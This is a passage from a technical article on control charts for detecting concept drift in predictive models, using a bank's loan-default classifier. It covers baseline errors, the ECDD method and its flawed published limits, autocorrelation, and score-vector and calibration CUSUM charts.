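The last two equations have no term for an error because an error when the sum is at 2 or 3 ends the run. Solving the four equations gives A₀ ≈ 103, which is the ARL0 of a chart that starts at zero. The ARL0 would be 63 with the limit at 3 and 377 with the limit at 5. These values are far apart because the sum takes only whole values, so the analyst can't get an ARL0 of exactly 200 with this chart.

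The bank's CUSUM works the same way. If the analyst rounds its steps so that an error adds 7 and a correct prediction subtracts 1, the analyst gets just over a hundred equations, which a computer solves at once. For an EWMA chart, whose statistic can take almost any value, the analyst divides the range below the limit into narrow bands and treats each band as a state.

Both methods also show whether the limits are poor at detecting changes in one direction. When a statistic has a skewed distribution, symmetric three-standard-deviation limits can make an alarm less likely after some changes than when nothing has changed. In such cases, Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend setting the limits at chosen percentiles of the statistic's distribution.

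### What does a wrong baseline do to ARL0?

An error rate estimated from 20 days of data (4,000 predictions) has a standard error of √(0.09/4,000), or about 0.47 percentage points, so about three baselines in ten will be off by more than half a point. The next table shows what happens to the bank's p-chart when the true rate is 10%.

| Estimated baseline rate | Alarm raised at | Real ARL0, in days | Average days to detect a rise to 15% |
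|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0% | 31 errors | 105 | 2.2 |
| 9.5% | 32 errors | 187 | 2.7 |
| 10.0% | 33 errors | 343 | 3.3 |
| 10.5% | 35 errors | 1,275 | 5.4 |
| 11.0% | 36 errors | 2,579 | 7.2 |

Underestimating the baseline rate by half a percentage point nearly halves ARL0, while overestimating it by the same amount more than triples ARL0. A CUSUM is more sensitive to such errors than a p-chart. If the analyst assumes a rate of 10% and the true rate is 11%, ARL0 falls from 69,000 predictions to about 17,000 for the p-chart and about 10,000 for the CUSUM with h = 6.5.

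A longer baseline reduces the standard error only slowly. To bring it down to 0.1 points, the bank would need 90,000 predictions, or 450 days of data. Zwetsloot and colleagues conclude that a chart generally needs an impractically large baseline to perform almost as well as one with known parameters. Software defaults are much smaller, such as the 100 observations that Minitab's *Control limit calculation details* gives for continuous data.

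The bank could instead start with a modest baseline and improve the estimate as new data arrive. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend regularly checking whether the baseline still fits, using recent data that raised no alarm. But a slow deterioration may also raise no alarm, and each update would then move the baseline a little closer to the worse error rate.

Self-starting charts, which Hawkins proposed in 1987, begin monitoring after only a few observations and update their estimates after every point that raises no alarm. Their performance depends heavily on the early estimates, and they require strong assumptions about the data that may be impossible to check, so other researchers have advised adding a full baseline study once enough data have accumulated.

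### ECDD, a chart that estimates its baseline as it runs

Ross and colleagues took a similar approach in their method, ECDD (EWMA for Concept Drift Detection). It follows two averages of the same error stream. The first is a plain average of all errors so far, p̂ₜ, which serves as the baseline. The second is an EWMA, Zₜ, which reacts faster to recent errors. After each prediction the algorithm

1. updates p̂ₜ and Zₜ with the new error, 0 or 1;
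2. calculates σ, the standard deviation of Zₜ, from the usual EWMA formula with λ = 0.2, using √(p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ)) as the standard deviation of one prediction;
3. finds a multiplier Lₜ from a formula that depends on p̂ₜ and the chosen ARL0;
4. raises an alarm if Zₜ is greater than p̂ₜ + Lₜσ.

The multiplier has to change with p̂ₜ because the distribution of the errors does. When errors are rare, a run of two or three lies many standard deviations above the average, so the same multiplier would give a different false-alarm rate at 2% errors than at 20%. Running a new simulation after every prediction would take too long. Ross and colleagues therefore ran the simulations in advance for many error rates and fitted a polynomial to the resulting multipliers. For an ARL0 of 400 it is

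L = 3.97 − 6.56p̂ + 48.73p̂³ − 330.13p̂⁵ + 848.18p̂⁷.

Evaluating the polynomial takes almost no time, and nobody has to refit it for a new classifier.

A second version of ECDD adds a warning level that uses half the alarm's multiplier. When Zₜ crosses the warning level, the algorithm starts storing observations. If an alarm follows, the classifier restarts with the stored observations as its first training data. If Zₜ falls back below the warning level, the algorithm discards them. Ross and colleagues chose one half by experiment and describe the choice as slightly arbitrary.

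Like other running baselines, p̂ drifts towards the new error rate after a change. If the rate rises from 10% to 15% after 1,000 predictions and no alarm comes in the next 1,000, p̂ will have risen to about 12.5%.

### Can the ECDD limit table be right?

The preprint of the ECDD paper gives polynomials for the control limit multiplier at three values of ARL0. The table below evaluates these polynomials at four error rates. A longer ARL0 requires a wider limit, so the multipliers should increase down each column.

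| Intended ARL0 | p̂ = 5% | p̂ = 10% | p̂ = 20% | p̂ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.45 | 2.15 | 1.57 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 3.65 | 3.36 | 2.95 | 2.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.91 | 2.54 | 2.92 |

The row for 1,000 can't be right at low error rates. It gives a narrower limit than the row for 100 until the error rate reaches about 12%, and a narrower one than the row for 400 until about 25%. Its limit also increases with the error rate, while the limits in the other two rows decrease.

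At an error rate of 10%, σ settles at 0.1, so the row for 1,000 puts the limit at 0.291. An error raises Z to at least 0.2, and after two correct predictions Z is still at least 0.128. Another error then raises it to at least 0.302, above the limit. Any two errors within three predictions of each other therefore raise an alarm. This happens after 47 predictions on average, so a user who asks for one false alarm per 1,000 predictions would get at least one per 47 on average.

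The row for 100 has a smaller problem of the same kind. Its limit at 10% is 0.315, but two errors that are adjacent or separated by one correct prediction take Z to at least 0.328. The small CUSUM above, with its limit at 3, raises an alarm in exactly these cases and has an ARL0 of 63, so the real ARL0 of this row is at most 63 when the baseline is exactly 10%. At an error rate of 50%, which is plausible for a classifier that has just restarted, the rows for 100 and 1,000 both give negative multipliers, which put the limit below the average.

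The preprint's pseudo-code also omits the square root from the formula above, using p̂(1 − p̂), the variance of one prediction. At an error rate of 10%, this replaces 0.3 with 0.09. Even with the row for 400, the limit would then be about 0.201, and almost every error would raise an alarm. This is clearly a misprint, since the full formula in the preprint's text includes the root.

The preprint's table may be out of date. The journal printed a one-page correction to the published article later the same year, *Erratum to "Exponentially weighted moving average charts for detecting concept drift"* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012). Three of the four researchers returned to the problem of an unknown baseline in *Sequential monitoring of a Bernoulli sequence when the pre-change parameter is unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2013).

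As of June 2025, at least one software package, heimdall for R, repeats the suspicious row for 1,000 unchanged. Its code, *Adapted EWMA for Concept Drift Detection (ECDD) method*, includes the missing square root, but the last coefficient in the row for 400 is 987.23 instead of 848.18, apparently copied from the row below. The difference is negligible at an error rate of 10%.

The heimdall code has a more serious fault in its running average. The correct update is p̂ₜ = p̂ₜ₋₁ + (Xₜ − p̂ₜ₋₁)/t, but the code leaves out the first term, so its estimate of the error rate stays close to zero. With the default settings, if there has been no earlier alarm, the first error after the 30-observation start-up always raises one.

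Other packages differ in what they let the user choose. The Python library Frouros lists a default ARL0 of 400 on its settings page, *ECDDWTConfig*, which avoids the worst row. CapyMOA, another Python library, has settings for λ and the minimum number of observations but none for ARL0. The same is true of *module change_detection.tornado.ewma*, which Haug (2022) adapted from an earlier framework called Tornado. Ross and colleagues saw control over false alarms as ECDD's main advantage over its rivals, but users of these two versions can't set the false alarm rate directly.

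Anyone who needs a particular false-alarm rate from ECDD should use simulation to find the control limit for their model's error rate, and test the software on an artificial stream that contains no change.

### Errors that depend on earlier errors

Even a correctly calculated limit can fail if the errors are not independent. Several of the bank's borrowers may work for the same employer, and if it closes, they may all miss payments in the same few weeks. The model will then make many errors for several days in a row before returning to normal.

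A p-chart judges each day separately, so correlation between days mainly causes its false alarms to arrive in groups. Charts that combine several days suffer more. Suppose neighbouring daily error rates have a correlation of φ, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further day. The variance of the EWMA is then larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

(1 + φ(1 − λ))/(1 − φ(1 − λ)).

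For φ = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, the factor is 1.63, so the standard deviation is 28% larger. A limit meant to be three standard deviations above the baseline is therefore only 2.35 above it. If the values are roughly normal, any given point is about seven times as likely to exceed the limit as the analyst intended.

On an individuals chart, positive correlation between consecutive points shrinks the moving ranges used to set the limits. When that correlation is 0.5, the limits are only 2.1 true standard deviations from the centre instead of 3, and an unchanged process falls outside them about once in 29 points instead of once in 370.

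The usual remedy, according to Zwetsloot and colleagues, is a residual chart. The analyst fits a time-series model to the baseline error rates, uses it to forecast each day's rate from earlier rates, and charts the difference between the actual and forecast rates. If the time-series model is adequate, those differences are close to independent and the ordinary limits apply.

Charting residuals slows detection because the time-series model soon begins to forecast the higher error rate. Suppose φ = 0.5 and the error rate rises by two of its own standard deviations. The full rise appears in the residual on the first day, but from the second day the forecast includes half of it. A residual chart with three-standard-deviation limits takes about 24 days on average to raise an alarm, compared with 6.3 days for an individuals chart to detect a shift of the same size in independent data.

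A simpler remedy is to chart weekly error rates instead of daily ones. Averaging over time reduces noise and correlation, but the bank must wait until the end of the week, and a problem that lasts one day may disappear in the average. A third option is to keep the daily chart and widen its limits, using simulated streams with the same correlation as the baseline to set them. This restores ARL0 but makes real changes harder to detect. Malela-Majika (2026) notes that traditional methods often perform poorly when successive values are correlated (autocorrelation), and introduces two new EWMA charts.

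Correlated errors can also suggest how to improve the model. If the errors cluster by employer, adding information about employers may improve the model and so reduce the correlation, without any change to the chart.

### Weekly and seasonal cycles

Regular cycles produce more predictable dependence. Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of weekday applications and 15% of weekend ones, perhaps because weekend applicants submit less complete forms. The average over the week is still 10%. With a single alarm level of 33 errors, about three in ten weekend days would raise a false alarm.

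The single level also makes the chart less sensitive from Monday to Friday. If the weekday error rate rises from 8% to 12%, the chart takes an average of 27 weekdays to signal. If the limits are calculated from the weekday baseline alone, the chart signals at 28 errors and takes an average of 4.6 weekdays to do so. The corresponding weekend level is 46 errors.

Limits like these, which depend on the date, are called time-adjusted limits. To show all days on one chart with the same limits, the analyst can take each day's error rate, subtract the expected rate for that type of day, and divide by the standard deviation for that type.

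Each extra type of day needs its own baseline. In ten weeks the bank collects 50 weekdays but only 20 weekend days, so the weekend limits will be less reliable. Yearly cycles are even harder to estimate because a year of data includes only one December, so the bank can't tell whether a high error rate that month was seasonal or had a special cause. A regression on the weekday and month needs fewer estimates than a separate baseline for every combination, but it assumes that the weekly pattern is the same all year.

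The analyst could avoid modelling the cycle by subtracting the error rate of the same weekday one week earlier from each day's rate. However, the difference between two independent error rates has a standard deviation 41% larger than one rate alone. A lasting rise also shows up for only a week, because after that the comparison days have the higher rate too.

Time-adjusted limits can also make a known weakness look acceptable. Once the bank sets a separate weekend baseline, a 15% error rate on weekends counts as in control, even if the errors come from incomplete forms, which the bank could fix.

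### When very large batches make the limits too narrow

The binomial formula leaves out real differences between days, such as small changes in the mix of borrowers. With 200 predictions a day, random variation hides these differences, but with 20,000 it doesn't. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion.

Suppose the bank now makes 20,000 predictions a day and records these error rates over ten ordinary days:

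9.6%, 10.3%, 10.9%, 10.1%, 9.4%, 9.9%, 10.6%, 10.2%, 9.3%, 9.7%.

The average is 10.0% and the binomial standard deviation is 0.212 percentage points, so the limits of an ordinary p-chart are 9.4% and 10.6%. The third and ninth of the ten days fall outside them.

David Laney's p′ chart ("p-prime"), which he published in 2002, widens the limits by the amount of extra variation in the baseline. The analyst first converts each day's error rate to a standardised value, by subtracting the average and dividing by the binomial standard deviation for that day's batch size. The average difference between neighbouring standardised values, ignoring signs, is 2.99 in this example. Dividing by 1.128, as on an individuals chart, gives σ_z = 2.65. The daily rates therefore vary 2.65 times as much as the binomial formula predicts. The new limits are

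p̄ ± 3σ_z√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n) = 10% ± 3 × 2.65 × 0.212 points,

or 8.3% and 11.7%, and all ten days fall inside them. Ten days are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for reliable limits. If σ_z had been close to 1, the p′ chart would have been almost identical to the ordinary p-chart.

When all batches are the same size, the p′ chart has the same limits as an individuals chart of the daily error rates. The p′ chart is useful when batch sizes differ because it gives small batches wider limits than large ones.

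Wider limits delay detection. If the bank's error rate rises to 11%, the p-chart would probably signal on the first day, while the p′ chart would take about nine days on average. Larger batches wouldn't help much, because most of the variation comes from real differences between days. Five times as many predictions would reduce the standard deviation of the daily error rate only from 0.56 to 0.53 percentage points.

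The p′ chart also treats all the day-to-day variation in the baseline as ordinary. Zwetsloot and colleagues make this point about individuals charts of proportions, which work well only if the variation between batches comes from common causes and sampling error. If an unreliable data feed caused the bad days in the baseline, the p′ chart would not flag the same fault in future. The method does not remove correlation between days either, and this correlation makes σ_z too small.

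With very large batches, the analyst should also decide how large a change must be to justify action. A rise from 10.0% to 10.3% may be statistically clear but too small to act on. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest widening the limits of a Shewhart or EWMA chart, or raising the allowance of a CUSUM, so that the chart detects only changes of practical importance.

### Many charts at once

An overall error rate can hide a problem in one group of borrowers, so the bank may want a separate chart for each region. Suppose it operates in 20 regions with 200 borrowers a day in each, and every chart raises an alarm at 33 errors. Each chart gives a false alarm once in 343 days on average, but if the regions are independent, at least one chart will give a false alarm on about one day in 18. With 100 regions, that rises to about one day in four.

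To bring the combined ARL0 back to at least 343 days, the bank has to raise the level on each chart from 33 errors to 38. Detecting a rise to 15% in a single region then takes about 14 days on average, up from 3.3. If the same 200 daily borrowers were divided among 20 regions, each chart would have only ten predictions a day and would take far longer to detect the same rise.

The bank can lessen this problem by choosing a few important groups in advance instead of charting every one. It could also combine the regions in one multivariate chart, which tracks several quantities together and has a single false-alarm rate. However, an alarm wouldn't immediately show which region has changed. If the bank keeps many separate charts, Zwetsloot and colleagues advise ranking their alarms so that staff investigate the most serious problems first.

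## Can a chart detect a change that leaves the error rate the same?

A chart of the error stream cannot detect such a change, because the stream behaves as it did before. Suppose the bank's model uses only whether a borrower has high debt and whether they recently started a new job, and no borrower has both. The model estimates a 60% chance of a missed payment for borrowers with high debt, 20% for those with a new job and 5% for everyone else, and it predicts a missed payment whenever the chance is above 50%. These estimates are correct at first. Then a recession begins, and employers lay off their newest staff. The table shows an average day before and after.

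| Group | Borrowers | Model predicts | Miss a payment, before | Errors, before | Miss a payment, after | Errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 20 | missed payment | 60% | 8 | 90% | 2 |
| New job | 20 | payment | 20% | 4 | 70% | 14 |
| Everyone else | 160 | payment | 5% | 8 | 2.5% | 4 |
| All | 200 | | 12% | 20 | 18% | 20 |

The model makes 20 errors a day in both periods. It has become more accurate for two of the groups and much less accurate for the third, and the changes cancel. Any chart of its errors will raise alarms about as often as it did before the recession.

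The change still matters to the bank. It now has 36 missed payments a day instead of 24, so reserves based on the old estimates cover only two thirds of them. A model refitted to the new data would also predict missed payments for people with new jobs, and would make 12 errors a day, an error rate of 6%.

### Is such drift worth looking for?

Ross and colleagues considered such drift too rare and harmless to be a priority. In *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020) treat it as a main reason to look beyond error rates. They compare the old model with the one the user could have had after an update.

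Their example has a single input x, drawn from a standard normal distribution cut off at ±4. The log-odds of the outcome are 2x, so the best classifier predicts a 1 when x is at least 0, and it is wrong 22.2% of the time. Then the relation becomes steeper and moves to the right, with log-odds of 4(x − 0.59). The old classifier is still wrong 22.2% of the time, but moving its cut-off from 0 to 0.59 would reduce the error rate to about 11%. (The paper gives the new parameters as 0.59 and 4, which reads as if 0.59 were the intercept. With that intercept the error rate would fall to about 14%, so 0.59 must be the cut-off.)

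In both this example and the bank's, the error rate stays the same only because gains in one place happen to match losses in another. The examples show only that such drift is possible, and Ross and colleagues are probably right that exact cancellation is rare. Partial cancellation requires much less of a coincidence. If the recession had raised the bank's error rate from 10% to 11%, the p-chart would have taken months to signal, even though the missed-payment rate among people with new jobs had more than tripled. The stronger argument for other charts is therefore that they may detect ordinary drift sooner.

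### Why the average score is zero

Zhang and colleagues chart the score vector instead of the error. The score vector is the gradient of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. Each component shows which way and how strongly that observation would push one parameter if the analyst refitted the model.

For logistic regression the score has a simple form. If p is the predicted probability, y is the outcome (0 or 1) and x is the vector of inputs, with a 1 in front for the intercept, then

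s = (y − p)x.

The bank's model has three parameters: an intercept, a coefficient for high debt and a coefficient for a new job. A borrower with high debt and no new job has x = (1, 1, 0) and p = 0.6. If this borrower misses a payment, the score is (0.4, 0.4, 0), and if they pay, it is (−0.6, −0.6, 0). As long as the true chance of a missed payment is 60%, the first two entries of the score each average 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

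The same holds for any model with a smooth likelihood, if its parameters are correct. The probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1 whatever the parameters θ are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Because the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P,

Σ P(y | x; θ) ∇log P(y | x; θ) = Σ ∇P(y | x; θ) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over the possible outcomes y. The left-hand side is the expected score.

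A weaker version of the result holds even though no real model is exactly correct. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters at which the gradient of the total log-likelihood is zero, so the scores average zero over the training data even if the model has the wrong form. If the relation later changes, different parameters will usually fit the new data better, and the scores at the old parameters will no longer average zero.

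At the bank, the gap between outcome and prediction now averages +0.3 for borrowers with high debt, +0.5 for those with a new job and −0.025 for everyone else. The average score over all 200 borrowers is (0.06, 0.03, 0.05). The changes in the three groups cancelled in the error rate because it counts every error as 1, whichever way the model was wrong, but the scores depend on the sign of each error and the borrower's inputs.

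### How to chart several scores at once

Single scores are noisy, so Zhang and colleagues average them with a multivariate EWMA (MEWMA) chart. It applies the usual EWMA formula to the whole vector of scores, which gives a vector of averages, z. The analyst then measures how far z is from its baseline average, s̄, with Hotelling's T² statistic,

T² = (zₜ − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (zₜ − s̄),

where Σ is a covariance matrix. With one parameter, T² is the squared distance from the baseline in standard deviations. With several, it also allows for the correlations between them, so a combination of values that rarely occur together counts as a large distance even if each is ordinary by itself. The chart needs only an upper limit, because a shift in any direction makes T² larger.

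Suppose the bank uses λ = 0.01 and sets Σ to the covariance matrix of z. (Zhang and colleagues use the covariance matrix of single scores, which makes T² and its limit smaller by the same factor.) Before anything changes, T² averages about 3, the number of parameters, and exceeds 16.3 about one time in 1,000. After the recession begins, its average climbs towards 45 and passes 16.3 after about 80 borrowers, less than half a day's worth. An error chart ignores the information that produces this rise. These figures assume that z is normally distributed, which is only roughly true when missed payments are rare.

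T² can cause false alarms when the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. The scores of a correct model still average zero in that case, but they may become more scattered, which alone can raise T². Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend running EWMA charts of the individual components beside the MEWMA chart. Wider scatter affects these charts less, and an analyst can see whether a line has moved to a new level or is only swinging more widely.

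### Which parameter has changed?

The component charts can also help find the cause of an alarm, but the raw components can mislead. In the bank's case, the intercept has decreased, because it describes borrowers with neither high debt nor a new job, and they now miss fewer payments. The intercept component still averages +0.06, which suggests an increase, because the component adds up the gaps for all borrowers, including the two groups whose risk went up.

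Zhang and colleagues separate the effects by multiplying the average score by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the average score responds to a change in each parameter. For the bank, the result is:

| Parameter | Average raw score | Estimated change after separation | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | +0.06 | −0.53 | −0.72 |
| High debt | +0.03 | +1.78 | +2.51 |
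| New job | +0.05 | +3.65 | +2.95 |

The estimates now have the right signs and order. They are not exact because the method treats the score as a linear function of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method becomes less reliable for very large changes in a logistic regression. The linear approximation affects the diagnosis but not the alarm.

Component charts are also useful before a model is deployed. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear regression to hourly bicycle rentals in the Washington area from 2010 to 2017, and the charts for the intercept and the year drifted steadily. Rentals had grown, but not linearly. After they divided each count by a power of the previous year's average, the drift largely disappeared from 2013 onwards. On later data, the revised model explained 88% of the variance, compared with 82% for the original.

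### How much sooner does a score chart signal?

Zhang and colleagues simulated streams from four kinds of regression model and suddenly shrank some of the coefficients. They compared the score chart with an EWMA chart, which tracked the error rate for classifiers and the absolute error for regression models. Both charts had the same median wait for a false alarm. They tried three values of λ, and the table shows each chart's best result. Waits are given as the median number of observations.

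| Model | Median wait with no change | Coefficients shrink by | Score chart | Error chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3,500 | 30% | 378 | 835 |
| | | 70% | 75 | 177 |
| Multinomial (five classes) | 5,500 | 50% | 246 | 929 |
| | | 90% | 97 | 316 |
| Linear | 1,200 | 10% | 247 | 899 |
| | | 50% | 19 | 27 |
| Poisson (counts) | 6,500 | 30% | 321 | 1,662 |
| | | 70% | 116 | 228 |

The score chart detected the change faster in every row, usually at least twice as fast, and these changes did not depend on cancellation. Its advantage was smallest for the large change in the linear model, which is easy to detect with any chart.

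The results for neural networks were similar but less uniform. When a network replaced the linear regression and the coefficients shrank by 10%, the score chart took 519 observations to signal with the smallest λ and 1,430 with the largest. The median wait for a false alarm was shorter than 1,430 observations, so the chart with the largest λ was useless for detecting this drift.

These simulations favour the score chart in one respect, because the analyst fits the right type of model to 10,000 training cases, and the scores then carry nearly all the information about a change in its coefficients. The rival chart for classifiers records only whether each prediction was right. A chart of the log-likelihood, which also uses the predicted probability, might have performed closer to the score chart, but the simulations did not include one.

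The researchers also simulated a change that left a classifier's error rate unchanged at 26%. The score chart signaled promptly, but the error chart never did. Refitting the model after the alarm would have reduced the error rate to 15%.

Their main example with real data uses 196,587 credit-card customers of a large financial company, of whom 1.8% defaulted within nine months of opening an account. They trained a logistic regression on data from 2003 to 2005, set the control limits using data from 2006 and monitored from January 2007 to August 2008. The score chart stayed above its limit from about March 2007, and the error chart from about January 2008, ten months later. A neural network with 50 hidden nodes gave nearly the same dates.

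Those dates already include the label delay, because each customer entered the data on the day they defaulted or, if they did not default, nine months after opening the account. The March 2007 alarm is therefore based largely on accounts opened in mid-2006.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the alarm, which came nine months before the stock market began to fall, could have been an early sign of the subprime mortgage crisis, but one episode can't show that. Nobody knows when the relation between the inputs and default changed, so it is also impossible to classify earlier alarms as true or false. The separated chart for the intercept had been above its centre line since about June 2006, in the middle of the baseline year, so the baseline was probably already drifting, which makes the control limits hard to interpret.

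The component charts gave the company information it could act on. The rising intercept meant that applicants with the same characteristics had become more likely to default. The coefficient of a risk score from an older model was falling, which makes sense because that model was built from even older data. In the raw charts, the coefficients of this score and a credit bureau's score had looked alike because the two scores had a correlation of 0.45.

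### Which models have scores to chart?

A score chart needs a likelihood that is differentiable in a fixed set of parameters. Linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks qualify. Wu and Apley exclude random forests and XGBoost, two widely used methods that combine many decision trees, because small changes in a tree's parameters don't change its likelihood smoothly. A bank that buys its predictions from another company usually can't compute scores, because it has no access to the parameters.

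The method applies in principle to large neural networks, but if a network has more parameters than training cases, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the analyst can't compute T². One remedy is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry of the matrix. Another is to chart only the parameters of the last layer. Wu and Apley did this with a network of a few thousand parameters, 33 of them in the last layer, and still detected changes in a simulated physical system. A last-layer chart can detect a change only if the change affects the relation between the last layer's inputs and the outcome.

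The form of the model also limits which changes can be detected from the scores. Suppose missed payments become more common among self-employed renters and salaried home-owners, and less common among self-employed home-owners and salaried renters. If the four groups are the same size and the changes balance, a logistic regression without a term for the combination of job and housing will have the same best-fitting coefficients as before, and its scores will still average zero. The scores of a linear regression will also still average zero if its forecasts become less precise but stay unbiased, although T² may rise because the scores are more scattered. A chart of absolute errors is therefore still worth keeping for regression models.

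### Setting the limit from the training data

Zhang and colleagues set the control limit at the value that only a share α of the T² values from held-out data exceed. If α is 0.001, the held-out data has to contain far more than 1,000 observations, and Wu and Apley put the practical minimum at about 10,000.

The chart's averaging makes the shortage worse. With λ = 0.01, the MEWMA behaves like an average of the last 199 observations, so neighbouring T² values are almost the same. A thousand of them contain only about as much information as five separate averages, which is too little to estimate a one-in-a-thousand event well.

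Wu and Apley instead use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data with replacement. This lets them use all the data both to fit the model and to set the limit. Their procedure has one loop inside another.

1. Draw a sample of n observations, with replacement, from the n training observations, and refit the model to it. About 37% of the observations will not be in the sample.
2. Compute the scores of these left-out observations under the refitted model. They stand in for future data.
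3. Draw a long stream of scores, with replacement, from the left-out scores, and run the MEWMA chart on it. Repeat this step, for example 200 times.
4. Go back to the first step and repeat the whole process, for example 100 times.
5. For each monitoring time i, set the limit at the value that a share α of all the simulated T² values exceed.

The outer loop accounts for the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, and the inner loop for the variation in future data. Without the outer loop, the limit would be too low. The limit changes with each observation at the start of monitoring, when the average contains few scores, but soon becomes constant.

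The basic version of this procedure has a bias. Real future observations come from the whole population, but each simulated stream comes from only about 0.368n left-out scores. Their average differs from the population average by chance, which adds variation that the real chart won't have. Wu and Apley work out that the variance of z in the simulation is too large by a factor of

k = [a + 3.72b/n] / [a + b/n],

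where a = λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ) and b = (1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)². They divide each simulated z by √k before computing T². In the long run, with n = 2,000 and λ = 0.01, k is about 1.25. With λ = 0.001 it is about 2.4, because a chart with a longer memory averages away more of the ordinary noise and leaves more of the bias. Without the correction, the limit is too high and the chart detects changes late. The paper's abstract describes the bias as an underestimate of variability, but the derivation shows the opposite.

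In their first example, Wu and Apley fitted a straight line to 2,000 training points and aimed for a false-alarm probability of 0.001 at each observation. The false-alarm rate stayed near that target with the bootstrapped limit but exceeded 0.06 with the older method. In a typical run, the relation changed at observation 201 and the chart signaled at observation 258.

The first example used only 50 repetitions, so a rate of 0.06 at one point in time means three false alarms, too few to measure the rate precisely. The second example, the simulated physical system, is more convincing because it used 8,000 repetitions. The new limit's false-alarm rate again stayed close to or below 0.001, while with low noise the older method's rate was nearly 100 times the target. Wu and Apley add that Zhang and colleagues designed their method for much larger samples, and that it does much better when the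 target is 0.01.

A false-alarm probability of 0.001 per observation doesn't mean an ARL0 of 1,000 on this chart, or on others that carry evidence over from earlier observations. False alarms come in clusters with long gaps between them, so the average wait for the first one will usually be longer than 1,000 observations. Wu and Apley found that calculating ARL0 by simulation took too much computation for their method, so users can't set it directly.

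Setting the limit takes longer for models that are slow to fit. The procedure took 3.2 minutes on one machine for the network in the second example, with 50 refits. A model that takes a day to train would need 50 days of computing, although the analyst can run the refits at the same time on different machines. The method also assumes independent observations. If several of the bank's borrowers work for the same employer, drawing them one by one breaks up the cluster and the limit will be too low.

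### Charting calibration instead of parameters

The bank can also detect the recession using only the model's predicted probabilities and the outcomes. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the rates at which events occur, so that about 20% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 20% miss a payment. After the recession begins, 70% of such borrowers miss one, so the model is no longer calibrated, although its error rate is the same.

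A simple chart of missed payments would detect the rise from 24 to 36 a day. But it would also raise an alarm if the bank accepted more borrowers with high debt, even if the model had predicted their risk correctly. Franck and colleagues avoid this with a CUSUM that compares each outcome with its predicted probability.

The analyst first has to describe the loss of calibration that the chart should detect, using two numbers, δ and γ, which change a predicted probability p to g according to

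ln(g/(1 − g)) = ln δ + γ ln(p/(1 − p)).

The number δ multiplies the odds, which shifts the log-odds. With δ = 2, a predicted probability of 50% becomes 67%. The number γ scales the log-odds. With γ = ½, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%, which corrects an overconfident model. If both are 1, the predictions don't change.

The rest works like the Bernoulli CUSUM, with g and p in place of the fixed rates p₁ and p₀. Each case adds a log-likelihood ratio:

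W = ln(g/p) if the event occurs, and W = ln((1 − g)/(1 − p)) if it does not.

For a doubling of the odds, the bank's three groups contribute the following amounts.

| Predicted risk, p | Risk if the odds double, g | Added after a missed payment | Added after a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | +0.644 | −0.049 |
| 20% | 33.3% | +0.511 | −0.182 |
| 60% | 75.0% | +0.223 | −0.470 |

A missed payment by a low-risk borrower is stronger evidence against the model than one by a high-risk borrower. While the predictions are calibrated, an average day's contributions total about −4.2, so the sum stays near zero. After the recession begins, they total about +4.1, and the sum would reach a limit of 6.5, like the one on the bank's Bernoulli CUSUM, in about two days. The chart detects the change even though it is not a simple doubling of the odds.

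With γ = 1 and one case at a time, the formula matches that of the risk-adjusted CUSUM, which Stefan Steiner and colleagues introduced in 2000 to monitor surgeons. Some surgeons take on sicker patients, so their results look worse on an unadjusted chart. Steiner's chart compares each death or survival with the patient's own risk. Franck and colleagues started from research on calibration and arrived at a more general version, which adds γ and allows several cases at each time step.

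A risk-adjusted chart uses the predicted probability and the direction of the mistake, so it can signal in the bank's case when a chart of right and wrong predictions can't. Wu and Apley still place risk-adjusted charts in essentially the same category as error-based ones, and both kinds do compare outcomes with predictions and need no access to the model's parameters.

### Limits that change with the predictions

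A fixed limit would not suit this chart well, because the size of each step depends on who applies for a loan. If the bank had mostly low-risk borrowers one week and mostly high-risk borrowers the next, the chance of a false alarm would change. Franck and colleagues therefore recalculate the limit at every time step by simulation. Xiaowu Zhang and William Woodall had proposed such dynamic probability limits for Steiner's chart in 2015.

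The computer runs, say, 5,000 simulated copies of the chart beside the real one. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws an outcome for each copy from the model's own predicted probability, as if the model were calibrated, and updates the copy's sum.
2. It sets the limit at the value that only a share α of the copies exceed.
3. It removes the copies above the limit and replaces them with duplicates of the others.

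The last step makes α the chance of a false alarm at each time, given none so far. ARL0 is then about 1/α, as on a p-chart, so the user can choose ARL0 directly. The method also needs no baseline period for setting the limits, because the predicted probabilities serve as the baseline. But they have to be calibrated when monitoring starts, or the CUSUM will accumulate the initial miscalibration and signal even if nothing has changed.

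Franck and colleagues tested the chart with α = 0.005, for a nominal ARL0 of 200 time steps, and predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the predictions were calibrated, the average run length was between 205 and 234 steps, depending on the setting. It differed from 200 because the outcomes, and therefore the sums, can take only certain values. The next table gives the average run length when the predictions were not calibrated.

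| Change | One case per step | Three cases per step |
|---|---|---|
| Odds double (δ = 2) | 37 | 20 |
| Odds halve (δ = ½) | 38 | 19 |
| Log-odds double (γ = 2) | 43 | 18 |
| Log-odds halve (γ = ½) | 28 | 16 |

The waits varied widely. With one case per step, a tenth of the runs ended within 8 steps of the odds doubling, and another tenth lasted more than 76.

The bank should expect slower detection for two reasons. Predictions near 50% carry the most information about a shift in the odds, and most of the bank's predictions are near 5%. The researchers also tuned each chart to the exact change they then simulated, which nobody can do in practice.

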